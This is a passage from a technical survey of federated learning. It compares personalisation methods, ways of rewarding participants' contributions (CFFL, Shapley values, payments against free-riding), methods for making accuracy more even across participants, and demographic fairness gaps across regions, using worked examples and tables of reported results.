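A participant can adapt the finished model without anybody else's cooperation. Yu and colleagues tested four methods, all of which start from the shared parameters $G$ and produce adapted parameters $A$:

- **Fine-tuning** continues gradient descent on the participant's own data and can change every parameter.
- **Fine-tuning the top layer** freezes the lower layers, which turn the input into useful features, and retrains only the layer that turns features into a prediction.
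- **A penalty for leaving the shared weights** adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(A_i-G_i)^2$ to the loss. $F_i$ estimates how much the shared model's predictions depend on parameter $i$, so important parameters move less.
- **Distillation** adds a term that penalises the adapted model when its predictions differ from the shared model's on the same inputs.

Distillation was hardly a separate method in this study, if the code followed the printed formula. With the chosen settings, the formula weights the loss on the participant's own answers at 34.2 and agreement with the shared model at 0.05.

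Adaptation raised mean accuracy on word prediction by 2.32 points after plain averaging, and by 2.12 points after training with either differential privacy or the median. On images, it added 2.98 points after plain averaging, 6.83 with differential privacy and 6.34 with the median. Fine-tuning only the top layer worked best after plain averaging. With either differential privacy or the median, the penalty worked better for users whose models were inaccurate.

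Yu and colleagues write that these gains make up for the accuracy lost to the protections, but this holds in only one of their four cases. On word prediction, adaptation recovered more than the 1.42 points lost to differential privacy, but less than the 2.81 lost to the median. On images, the protections lowered accuracy by 7.83 and 11.89 points, and adaptation recovered most of the first loss and about half of the second. The researchers suspect that the median keeps some users from influencing the model at all, which leaves those users with a poor starting point for adaptation.

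The count of 28 remaining losers is also probably a little too low, because it leaves out 903 users whose posts had too few distinct words or too little text, and some of them probably did better alone. Even if all 903 did, only 1.2% of users would have lost after plain averaging. The counts also appear to use whichever of the four methods worked best for each user on the test posts, whereas a real user would have to choose a method using other data.

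### Adaptation can overfit in its turn

Adapting a model means training it on one small dataset, so the problems of standalone training return. The model can fit chance patterns in the participant's records, and it can lose the ability to handle cases the participant rarely sees, even when it improves on common ones. Mansour and colleagues point out that fine-tuning has no theoretical guarantee against this forgetting.

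In the study of 15 people's movements, models adapted with five more epochs on one person's data recognised more than 80% of their owner's activities, and on average did better on that data than the shared model. On everyone's data, they recognised 55% to 70% of activities, compared with 81% for the shared model and 30% to 60% for the standalone ones. Adaptation therefore erased some, but not all, of what the models had learned from other people.

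Peretti and colleagues then removed one activity from each person's data and retrained the models. When they tested the models on the missing activity, the shared model beat the adapted one for all 15 people. They suggest keeping the unadapted model to screen for unusual activities. A hospital could do the same for rare conditions, but it would have to maintain two models and decide which to trust.

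A participant's model can score higher on its own data while losing general ability. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent methods on photographs. As the mix of classes became more uneven across participants, accuracy on their own data rose while accuracy on a balanced test of all classes fell. Part of the rise probably comes from an easier task, as in the benchmarks that give each participant two classes.

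The method used to adapt a shared model makes a big difference. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, fine-tuned shared models for 15 epochs and tested each on its owner's data and on the other participants' data. Their preferred method trains only the top layer first, then all layers. The table gives both accuracies, with the owner's data first.

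| How participants differ | All layers | All layers, with penalty | Top layer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of image corruption (CIFAR-10-C) | 54.5% / 44.2% | 61.8% / 53.6% | 63.6% / 55.4% |
| Source of digit images (Digit5) | 91.2% / 67.9% | 92.1% / 81.4% | 91.2% / 82.8% |
| Misleading cues in chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 76.2% / 76.3% | 76.4% / 76.6% | 77.6% / 77.5% |
| Mix of classes (CIFAR-10) | 87.2% / 16.7% | 89.8% / 17.4% | 90.2% / 17.7% |

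On the digits, training the top layer first preserved 15 points of accuracy on other participants' data without reducing accuracy on the owner's own data, so much of the forgetting was avoidable. When ordinary fine-tuning starts, the top layer doesn't yet fit the participant's data, and its errors cause large changes in the layers below. Training the top layer first removes many of those errors.

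On the corrupted images, ordinary fine-tuning scored 9 points lower than this method even on the owner's data, which suggests overfitting in the strict sense. When participants had very different mixes of classes, no method preserved much accuracy on other participants' data.

Fine-tuning can also give a participant a worse model than the unadapted shared one. *Motley* measured this on data from real users and tuned the settings for every method. It tested participants who had not helped train the shared model, using half of each participant's examples for adaptation or standalone training and the other half for testing.

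| Task | Standalone | Shared | Fine-tuned | Participants whom fine-tuning hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 59.4% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 5.2% |
| Next word, Stack Overflow posts | 6.2% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 14% |
| Photographs of landmarks | 17.3% | 56.4% | 77.3% | 5.6% |
| Next word, English and Spanish TED talks | 5.6% | 16.0% | 16.2% | 40% |

Participants with few examples were the most likely to lose accuracy by adapting the shared model. Some apparent losses are noise from small test sets, while others arise because every participant used the same learning rate and number of epochs. The settings with the best mean accuracy hurt more participants than some other settings did. *Motley* sensibly recommends accepting the adapted model only if it beats the shared one by some margin on held-out examples.

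### Between standalone and shared models

A participant can combine shared and private parts instead of adapting a finished model. The simplest combination is a weighted mixture of the participant's own model and the shared one. Hussaini and colleagues mix the parameters after each round and set the mixing weights by data size. A participant with more than ten times the average amount of data keeps 90% of its own parameters, while one with half the average or less keeps 10%.

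This rule depends only on the relative size of participants' datasets. If all participants hold equal amounts of data, each keeps 25% of its own parameters, whether it has 30 records or 30,000. But in the earlier mean-estimation example with many partners, a participant with 30 records should give its own estimate a weight of 75%, and one with 30,000 should give it almost 100%.

Another approach shares the lower layers of a network but gives each participant a private top layer, or head, which it never sends to the server. Participants learn common features, but each can turn those features into answers in its own way. *BLEND* (2026), which adapts models that link images and text, found that enlarging the private part improved accuracy on participants' own data but gradually reduced it on other data.

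Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Federated Learning through Local Memorization*, give each participant a memory of its own examples. The participant runs the shared network on every training record and stores the network's internal representation next to the correct answer. For a new case $x$, it finds the ten stored examples with the most similar representations and lets them vote, with closer ones counting more. The final prediction mixes this vote with the shared model's output:

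$$h(x)=\lambda\,h_{\text{memory}}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

Each participant chooses $\lambda$ on held-out data. The network needs no further training, so a hospital could add new patients to the memory immediately. In the experiments, the best weight for the memory was above one half even with only about a hundred examples.

The table shows mean accuracy on participants' own data. The penalty method is Ditto, which trains a private model but penalises its distance from the shared one.

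| Dataset | Standalone | FedAvg | Fine-tuned | Penalty | Private heads | Mixture | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 71.0% | 83.4% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 85.3% | 84.1% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet shares | 57.6% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% | 77.7% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes each | 82.4% | 67.9% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 89.1% | 82.6% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ten classes each | 45.7% | 42.3% | 48.1% | 48.7% | 70.1% | 48.3% | 74.6% |
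| Next character, Shakespeare | 32.0% | 48.1% | 47.0% | 47.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% | 51.4% |

Private heads helped a lot when each participant had only ten of a hundred classes. A shared head has to distinguish all hundred, but each participant's training makes it less likely to predict the ninety that the participant lacks. On Shakespeare, where each participant is a character in a play, every method except the memory did slightly worse than FedAvg.

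The memory's lead over fine-tuning is less certain. On handwritten characters, *Motley* found that fine-tuning did better than the memory, at 90.3% against 87.6%. Fine-tuning added 5.9 points to the shared model there but only 0.9 points in the experiments by Marfoq and colleagues, who may not have got the best results from it. The memory also hurt 19.8% of *Motley*'s participants on this task, while fine-tuning hurt 5.2%.

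### Would better standalone models change the count?

The number of participants whose own model beats the shared one depends on how good the standalone models are, and researchers often tune those least. Yu and colleagues tried five learning rates for the shared word-prediction model and three for fine-tuning, but they report only one setting for the standalone models, with a learning rate of 1. In the federated runs, that rate gave 14.3% accuracy, compared with 19.3% at the best rate. The standalone models trained on each user's posts for many more epochs, so they may have needed a smaller rate. A search would probably have improved some of them, raising the share of users whose own model beat the shared one above 9.22%.

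Noise in the test scores has the opposite effect. Suppose a user's test posts contain 500 words, and on 10% of them exactly one of the two models is right. The difference in accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from chance alone. If most users truly gain a little, this noise turns more gains into apparent losses than losses into apparent gains. The 9.22% could therefore be too high or too low. The image counts have much less of this noise because every participant's score comes from the full test set.

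Tuning doesn't explain the larger pattern. Marfoq and colleagues searched the same five learning rates for the standalone models as for FedAvg. Standalone training still trailed by 12 to 16 points on handwriting, Shakespeare and CIFAR-10 split by a Dirichlet distribution, and did better only when each participant had a few classes. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) tried two alternative training methods for standalone models, and a fine-tuned shared model still did better. On Stack Overflow posts, standalone training trailed by almost 21 points in *Motley*, while accuracy varied between users with a standard deviation of only about 3, so hardly any user can have done better alone.

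A stronger challenge to these comparisons is that a participant training alone doesn't have to train the same network from random weights. *FedTune* (2022) started both standalone and federated training from large pretrained image models. FedAvg did better in most cases, including when participants had the same mix of classes, but standalone training was a strong competitor when the mixes differed extremely.

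Federation looks better on naturally divided business data. *FedIncome* (2026) predicted borrowers' incomes with 50 participants, one for each state. On later data, the federated model explained more of the variance than the standalone models did, by 15.2 percentage points for states with few records, 6.8 for those in the middle and 2.7 for those with many. Most states in each group gained. However, the standalone models used the same neural network as the federated one, and a small state might have done better alone with a simpler model or one pretrained for tabular data.

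*FedRSPO+* (2026) varied how many days of electricity data each of 19 participants had. With 60 days, the shared model still led to better decisions than the standalone model for 18 of them, and adapting the shared model made no meaningful difference.

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) let participants reject a shared model that didn't benefit them. With three methods that give each participant its own model, only 1% to 11% of participants kept accepting the shared model on CIFAR-10, and the shared model's accuracy stayed between 19% and 27%. The personalised models had raised the standard the shared model had to meet. But a shared model can be worth having even if it is worse than a participant's adapted version, because the adapted version depends on it. When deciding whether to refuse the shared model, a participant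 should therefore compare its adapted model with the best one it could train without the federation.

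## How the gains are shared among participants

Participants can disagree about joint training even when it makes all of them better off. Lyu, Xu and Wang give the example of several banks that could jointly train a model to score the credit of small and medium-sized businesses. The largest bank contributes the most data, but every bank gets the same model, and smaller rivals could use it to take the largest bank's customers. The largest bank may therefore refuse to join, or hold back its best data. Collaborative fairness would solve this by giving better models to banks that contribute more.

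The small banks can reply that they need the gain most. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a review of 121 papers, add that participants often contribute little because they lack resources or serve unusual populations. Giving such a participant a deliberately weakened model harms its patients or customers. On this view, the goal should be accuracy evenness, meaning that the model works about equally well for everybody. Xu, Nanda and Liang (2023), in *Designing Incentive Mechanisms for Fair Participation in Federated Learning*, expect participants with many resources to favour rewards for contribution and those with few to favour equal results.

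Sharing a model differs from sharing money because a model can be copied for free, as *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out. Giving a small hospital a worse model therefore saves a large one nothing. Doing so makes sense only if the participants compete, as banks do, or if the prospect of a better model persuades them to contribute more.

### How CFFL rewards contributions

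Lyu, Xu and Wang's method, Collaborative Fair Federated Learning (CFFL), gives participants different models by controlling how many of the combined updates each one receives. Every communication round has six steps:

1. Each participant trains on its own data, clips every parameter change to between −0.01 and 0.01, and uploads either all the changes or the largest tenth.
2. The server applies each upload separately to a model and measures that model's accuracy on a validation set.
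3. It divides each accuracy by the sum of all the accuracies, which gives a share $x$, and calculates $\sinh(5x)=(e^{5x}-e^{-5x})/2$. This function grows faster than $x$, so it widens the gap between strong and weak participants.
4. It averages the result with the participant's previous reputation, then rescales all reputations to add up to 1.
5. It removes participants whose reputation is below a threshold. The threshold is a third of the average reputation if datasets differ in size, and a sixth if they differ in the number of classes.
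6. It combines the uploads and sends each remaining participant some of the combined changes, largest first. The number is proportional to the participant's reputation multiplied by its amount of data (or its number of classes).

Suppose three banks hold equal amounts of data and each starts with a reputation of 1/3.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
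| Share $x$ | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| $\sinh(5x)$ | 4.69 | 3.63 | 0.82 |
| New reputation | 0.496 | 0.391 | 0.114 |
| Combined changes received | 100% | 79% | 23% |

Bank A's upload is three times as accurate as Bank C's, but its $\sinh$ value is 5.7 times as high. The threshold is 1/9, or 0.111, so Bank C barely stays in. If the scores are the same in the next round, its reputation falls to 0.092 and the server removes it.

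The printed formula gives past reputation little influence. Old reputations add up to 1, while the new $\sinh$ values in this example add up to about 9, so past reputation makes up only a tenth of the average. The penalty for weak participants also almost disappears in large groups. With 20 participants, $x$ is around 0.05 and $\sinh(5x)$ is nearly proportional to $x$, so a participant whose upload is three times as accurate gets only about three times the reputation.

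Dataset size often matters more than reputation. If Bank C had a tenth of Bank A's records, it would receive 2.3% of the changes instead of 23%. The server accepts these sizes without checking them, so a participant could gain by overstating its own.

### Accuracy and fairness together

Lyu, Xu and Wang measure collaborative fairness by the correlation between participants' standalone accuracies $x_i$ and the accuracies $y_i$ of the models they end up with:

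$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Standalone accuracy is used here as a proxy for contribution. The coefficient is 100% if final accuracy rises exactly in line with standalone accuracy, and negative if participants with higher standalone accuracy tend to get less accurate final models.

The table shows results for 20 participants with unequal amounts of data, who uploaded a tenth of their changes under DSSGD and CFFL. Adult is a census dataset for predicting whether somebody earns over $50,000 a year. The accuracies are for the best participant.

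| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST fairness | Adult accuracy | Adult fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 90.64% | – | 82.07% | – |
| DSSGD | 82.36% | −82% | 82.07% | 60% |
| FedAvg | 96.26% | 60% | 83.16% | −34% |
| CFFL | 93.25% | 99% | 82.72% | 81% |

On MNIST, every participant did better with CFFL than alone, but the best participant gained 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 under FedAvg. With 5 and 10 participants, its gain under CFFL was also just under half its gain under FedAvg. The participant that CFFL is meant to reward therefore gets a less accurate model than it would under FedAvg, although Lyu, Xu and Wang call the accuracies comparable. Its only advantage is a larger lead over the others, which could be useful to a bank competing with them but wouldn't make up for the lost accuracy at a hospital.

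On Adult, accuracy differed by about a point between the regimes, so there was little gain to share. The paper says that CFFL always beats standalone training. However, with five participants, a variant that starts with five epochs of local training reached 81.89%, against 81.93% for standalone training. The difference is two of about 4,700 test records, but it means the best participant had no measurable reason to join.

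### What the fairness coefficient misses

FedAvg's correlation coefficient on MNIST was 3% with 5 participants, −50% with 10 and 60% with 20. FedAvg normally gives every participant the same model, which makes the correlation undefined. To obtain a number, Lyu, Xu and Wang had participants upload and download in turn. This produced models with tiny differences in accuracy, so the coefficient mostly reflects noise. If the two accuracies were unrelated, the correlation would typically be about 50 points above or below zero with 5 participants, and about 33 points with 10. DSSGD's −82% with 20 participants is too extreme for noise to explain. Perhaps it reflects the order in which participants took turns.

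A high coefficient doesn't show that participants shared any gains. Suppose three participants have standalone accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. The coefficient is 100% if they keep training alone and gain nothing, and it is still 100% if joint training lowers all three accuracies by ten points. It is also 100% if joint training brings them to 90.0%, 90.1% and 90.2%, although the weakest participant then gains 20 points and the strongest only 0.2.

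Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, retested CFFL and similar methods with ten simulated participants. When only the amounts of data differed, CFFL's coefficient was 34% on clothing images and 46% on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of 15 and 31 points over three runs. These figures are far below the original ones, but they aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues tested each model on its owner's data. Testing this way can also inflate the coefficient, because some participants have easier test data, which raises both their standalone and their final accuracy. FedAvg scored as high as 88% in one setting, although it gives everyone the same model.

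They also predicted pancreatic cancer from the health records of 259,480 patients, treating each US state as a participant. FedAKD is their own method. FedSAC, like CFFL, rewards participants according to their contributions.

| Method | Fairness coefficient | Best participant's accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | – | 76.3% | 70.4% |
| FedAvg | −13% | 74.8% | 70.1% |
| CFFL | 53% | 73.3% | 69.6% |
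| FedSAC | 71% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| FedAKD | 78% | 79.0% | 71.2% |

With CFFL and FedSAC, participants were on average less accurate than if they had trained alone, so there was no average gain to share. Many states may have had little to learn from the others because they had over 5,000 patients each on average. FedAKD scored highest on fairness, although it does not measure contributions. Each participant in FedAKD keeps its own model and trains it partly to imitate the shared one, so the participant's final accuracy tends to follow its standalone accuracy.

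Standalone accuracy is also a poor measure of contribution, because it undervalues rare data. A participant with images of only one digit gets at most about 10% on a test of all ten digits, but if nobody else has that digit, the others can't learn to recognise it without that participant. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) gives an example with three data sources: one has 400 records, another has 300 that nobody else holds, and the last has 250 copied from the first. When each source is valued separately, the copied records score slightly higher than the unique ones (0.135 against 0.131), though they add nothing to the first source's data.

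### Shapley values

The usual remedy is to measure how much a participant adds to what the others already have. That depends on who joined earlier, so the Shapley value, from game theory, averages over all possible orders of joining. Let $v(S)$ be the quality of a model trained on the data of group $S$, and let $S_i^\pi$ be the participants who come before $i$ in order $\pi$. With $K$ participants, the value of participant $i$ is

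$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{K!}\sum_\pi\Big[v\big(S_i^\pi\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i^\pi\big)\Big]$$

The participants' values add up to the quality of the model they all train together, and participants who would improve every group's model by the same amount get equal values. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) also requires a participant's reward to rise whenever its data become more valuable to some group and nothing else changes.

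For example, suppose hospitals A and B hold identical data, which raise a model's accuracy by 10 points over guessing. Hospital C holds different data, which raise it by 8 points alone and by 15 points when combined with A's or B's. The Shapley values are 4.5 for A, 4.5 for B and 6 for C, so C gets the most despite having the worst standalone model. Participants can still game the method. If A and C were the only participants, A would get 8.5 and C 6.5. By registering the same data under two names, A could raise its total to 9.

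The scale used for $v$ also affects how the gains are shared. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value* argues for measuring ratios of quality instead of differences, since raising a weak model from 10% to 20% may matter more than raising a strong one from 90% to 92%. Differences also favour the first improvement, by 10 points to 2. But an improvement from 10% to 15% is larger than one from 80% to 90% when measured as a ratio, and smaller when measured as a difference. The step from 90% to 92% even counts for more than the step from 10% to 20% if the scale is the fraction of errors removed.

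An exact calculation requires a model for every possible group, which means 31 models for five hospitals and over a million for 20. Federated methods therefore use approximations. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, value a group by how closely the direction of its combined update matches that of everyone's. This takes little computation, but it can undervalue a participant with rare data, whose update may point in a different direction.

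The approximations also depend on the training algorithm. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, found that changing how the server combines updates made the same participants' rewards unstable. *FedRandom* (2026) notes that participants might then argue for whichever algorithm rewards them most. It proposes averaging many estimates, which reduces random variation but can't correct an error that all the estimates share.

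Participants can also contribute to qualities other than accuracy. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, used approximate Shapley values to measure each participant's contribution to a model's tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs and its equal treatment of demographic groups. No participant contributed the most to all of them, and the rankings were largely independent.

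Shapley values may be more useful for detecting bad data than for dividing rewards. In *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, Kuznetsov and Wang (2026) used a similar score to weight participants' updates on CIFAR-10 when 20% or 50% of participants had corrupted labels. Their method gave those participants little weight and reached the highest accuracy of the methods they compared.

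### Free-riding and payment

A free-rider takes the shared model but contributes little or nothing. The earlier mean-estimation model shows how this can affect honest participants too. Suppose $K$ hospitals draw records from the same distribution, collecting a record costs $c$, and each hospital wants to minimise its error plus its own cost. A hospital that works alone with $n$ records minimises $m/n+cn$, so it collects $\sqrt{m/c}$ records. In a federation the error is $m/N$, where $N$ is the total number of records, so every hospital stops collecting once $N$ reaches $\sqrt{m/c}$, the number one hospital would collect alone. Minimising the sum of all the hospitals' errors and costs would require $\sqrt{Km/c}$ records.

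For five hospitals with $m=10$ and $c=0.001$, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Records per hospital | Error | Cost per hospital | Error plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Federation, each in its own interest | 20 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| Federation, best for the group | 45 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.089 |

The federation still benefits everyone, but only by saving collection costs, since the estimate is no more accurate than before. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) likewise notes that free-riding reduces everyone's contribution, and lists payments and degraded data as the usual ways to prevent it.

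CFFL is a form of the second remedy. In one experiment, a participant uploaded random values instead of real updates, and CFFL always removed it early. A smarter free-rider might avoid removal when participants upload only a tenth of their changes. In that case, the server tests each upload by adding it to a combined model that it keeps, so under the printed formula a participant that uploaded only zeros would score as high as the combined model. Taik and colleagues object more generally that catching free-riders is a matter of security, and that calling it fairness makes it harder to notice when a scheme penalises honest participants with unusual data. An earlier scheme by Lyu and colleagues has participants rate one another's credibility instead of relying on a server's judgement.

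Paying participants who contribute more allows everyone to have the best model. Lin and colleagues argue that this is difficult in practice because it is unclear who would provide the money or what an update is worth, and participants paid only after training can't know in advance what they will get. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) attributes free-riding to rewards that depend directly on the shared model's accuracy, and proposes a scoring rule that makes contributing worthwhile for each participant.

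Even well-designed payments can't always achieve both fairness and efficiency. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) analyses two payment rules. One gives participants their full Shapley shares, but they then don't contribute the amounts that would be best for the group. The other leads them to contribute those amounts, but guarantees full Shapley shares only when all participants are alike. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, prioritise stability instead, choosing payments that minimise the greatest dissatisfaction of any subgroup so that none has a strong reason to break away.

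### Making accuracy more even

FedAvg minimises the average loss, so it can leave a few participants with a very poor model. The most direct alternative is to minimise the highest loss of any participant, which is the minimax objective of agnostic federated learning (AFL). Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a compromise called q-FFL, which minimises

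$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

where $p_k$ is participant $k$'s share of the data and $F_k$ its loss. The gradient of this sum weights each participant's own gradient by $p_kF_k^q$, so participants with higher losses have more influence. Setting $q=0$ gives the usual average loss, and a very large $q$ gives the minimax objective.

The earlier example of participants A and B, whose losses are $\tfrac12w^2$ and $2(w-1)^2$, shows the cost of evenness.

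| $q$ | Best $w$ | A's loss | B's loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.716 | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.209 |
| 5 | 0.681 | 0.232 | 0.204 | 0.218 |
| No limit (minimax) | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Making the losses equal leaves B worse off by 0.142 and A better off by 0.098. A has already made most of this gain at $q=1$, where the mean loss has risen by less than 5%.

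In the experiments by Li and colleagues, q-FFL sometimes made accuracy more even between participants with almost no loss for those with the highest accuracy. On data from a network of vehicle sensors, $q=5$ raised the accuracy of the worst tenth of participants from 43.0% to 69.9%, lowered that of the best tenth only from 95.7% to 94.0%, and left mean accuracy at about 87%. On four datasets, q-FFL cut the variance of accuracy between participants by 45% on average. The trade-off was clearer when three participants each held images of one type of clothing. The strongest setting of q-FFL raised accuracy on shirts from 66.0% to 74.7%, but lowered it on pullovers from 84.5% to 77.9% and on T-shirts from 85.9% to 78.7%.

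Giving more weight to participants with high losses assumes that the model can learn from their data. Lin and colleagues tested q-FFL with 30 participants, many of whose images contained added noise. On MNIST, its accuracy averaged 10% over the training run, no better than guessing, while FedAvg's averaged 48%. They attribute this result to q-FFL giving the most weight to the noisiest data.

Their own method is meant to combine the two ideals. It estimates each participant's contribution, then sends the latest model more often to those who contribute more, while ensuring that everyone gets it regularly. The weakest participant averaged 60% accuracy over the run, compared with 28% when training alone. A single setting controls how strongly contributions affect rewards. At one value, the correlation between contribution and reward was about 0.7, but participants' accuracies differed by only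 about a tenth of a percentage point, which would hardly persuade the large bank to join.

Newer methods adjust for conflicts between participants' updates instead of only reweighting their losses. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) changes the direction of FedAvg's update just enough that a small step in the new direction lowers the loss of every participant in the round. It also includes participants from the last ten rounds. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, five per round, and very uneven mixes of classes. FedLF and CRAFT also adjust for conflicting updates.

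| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between participants | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.1% | 19.6 | 18.7% |
| AFL (minimax) | 26.8% | 18.5 | 7.2% |
| q-FFL | 50.6% | 17.2 | 24.0% |
| CRAFT | 65.1% | 15.5 | 32.0% |
| FedLF | 65.6% | 13.0 | 38.6% |
| FedPCD | 71.9% | 10.1 | 52.9% |

The most even method here was also the most accurate, so sharing gains evenly need not lower average accuracy. When each round includes only five participants with very different data, FedAvg's updates keep undoing each other. A method that avoids this learns faster for everyone, which explains part of FedPCD's lead. Across all settings, FedPCD matched FedAvg's final accuracy in 10% to 44% of the rounds. However, its figures are the best of six parameter settings, and with ten participants per round its lead over FedLF in mean accuracy shrank to 0.2 points.

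The ranking of the newer methods is less certain. FedLF did better than CRAFT in the table, but *CRAFT* (2026) reports more than three times FedLF's accuracy for the worst tenth on CIFAR-10 with a different network. *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) instead penalises differences between participants' gradients, and reports more even accuracy with a similar or higher mean.

Personalisation can also make accuracy more even, since participants with different needs no longer have to share one compromise model. In the blood-count study, for example, the spread in accuracy between centres narrowed. The FedPCD experiments don't test this properly. They include the penalty method Ditto, but its results on clothing images are identical to FedAvg's, evidently because Irshaid and colleagues tested Ditto's shared model instead of participants' private ones.

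A small spread can also mean that the model performs badly for every participant. On CIFAR-100, AFL had the smallest spread in all six settings, but its mean accuracy was between 6% and 15%, while the best methods reached 18% to 36%. The accuracy of the worst participants is more informative, though it is hard to measure. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) points out that a participant with very uneven data may have test records from only one class, so a model that always predicts that class would get a perfect score. It therefore tests each model on a common test set and scores only the classes the participant holds.

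The lowest accuracy among participants is also a noisy measure. If ten participants all had a true accuracy of 80% and each tested on 100 records, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 74% on average. A method can therefore appear to fail one participant when it serves all ten equally well. Averaging over the worst-performing tenth helps when there are hundreds of participants, but five hospitals are too few for this. Each hospital then needs enough test records of its own for a reliable estimate.

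## Fairness between demographic groups under each regime

A shared model can be equally accurate at all five hospitals and still make more errors about women than about men at each one, so similar accuracy across hospitals doesn't guarantee a small fairness gap between demographic groups.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether each applicant earns over $50,000, and approves everyone who gets a yes. The bank checks the model on 100 men and 100 women whose incomes it knows.

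| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners approved | 32 of 40 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Others approved | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All approved | 38% | 16% |

*Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in every group, so the gap here is 0.22. *Equalised odds* requires the same approval rate among people with the same true outcome. The rates differ by 0.20 among high earners and by 0.05 among the others, and the equalised-odds gap is the larger difference, 0.20. For a prediction $\hat Y$, a true outcome $Y$ and a group $A$, the two gaps are

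$$\Delta^{DP}=\max_{a,a'}\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a')\big|$$

$$\Delta^{EO}=\max_{a,a',y}\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a',Y=y)\big|$$

A perfectly accurate model would have no equalised-odds gap, but its demographic-parity gap would still be 0.20, because 40% of the men and 20% of the women are high earners. Closing that gap would take at least 20 wrong predictions among the 200 applicants. A model's demographic-parity gap can therefore grow simply because the model has become better at predicting a real difference.

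### Fair at each participant, unfair overall

Both gaps also depend on the population. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a college with two departments. One accepts 20% of its applicants and the other 80%, and neither treats women and men differently. But 90 of the 100 applicants to the first department are women, compared with 10 of 100 at the second, so the college as a whole accepts 26% of women and 74% of men. The global gap is 0.48 even though both local gaps are zero. The global gap can also be zero when the local gaps are not, if one participant's model favours men, another's favours women, and the two cancel out.

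Wang and colleagues prove that if no local demographic-parity gap exceeds $\alpha$, the global gap is at most $\alpha+\beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest relative difference between any participant's ratio of women to men and the overall ratio. For the college, $\beta$ is 8, which makes the bound useless because no gap can exceed 1. If women made up 55% of applicants to one department and 45% to the other, $\beta$ would be 0.22. Two fair departments could then produce a global gap of at most 0.10, so the bound is loose even when participants are similar.

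### Fifty-one census regions

In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) measured local gaps under all three regimes. In three tasks, small neural networks used census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, had public health insurance or had a job. The participants in these tasks were the 50 American states and Puerto Rico, each with 1,000 training and 2,000 test records. For a fourth task, Chang and Shokri divided celebrity photographs at random among participants and trained networks to predict whether the person was young. The federated models used FedAvg, and every participant took part in every round.

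The table shows averages over participants and five training runs, with each model tested on the participant's own population.

| Task and groups | Accuracy: standalone | Pooled | Federated | Equalised-odds gap: standalone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.785 | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, race | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.785 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
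| Insurance, sex | 0.683 | 0.714 | 0.709 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Insurance, race | 0.683 | 0.714 | 0.709 | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, sex | 0.759 | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, race | 0.759 | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Faces, sex | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.863 | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

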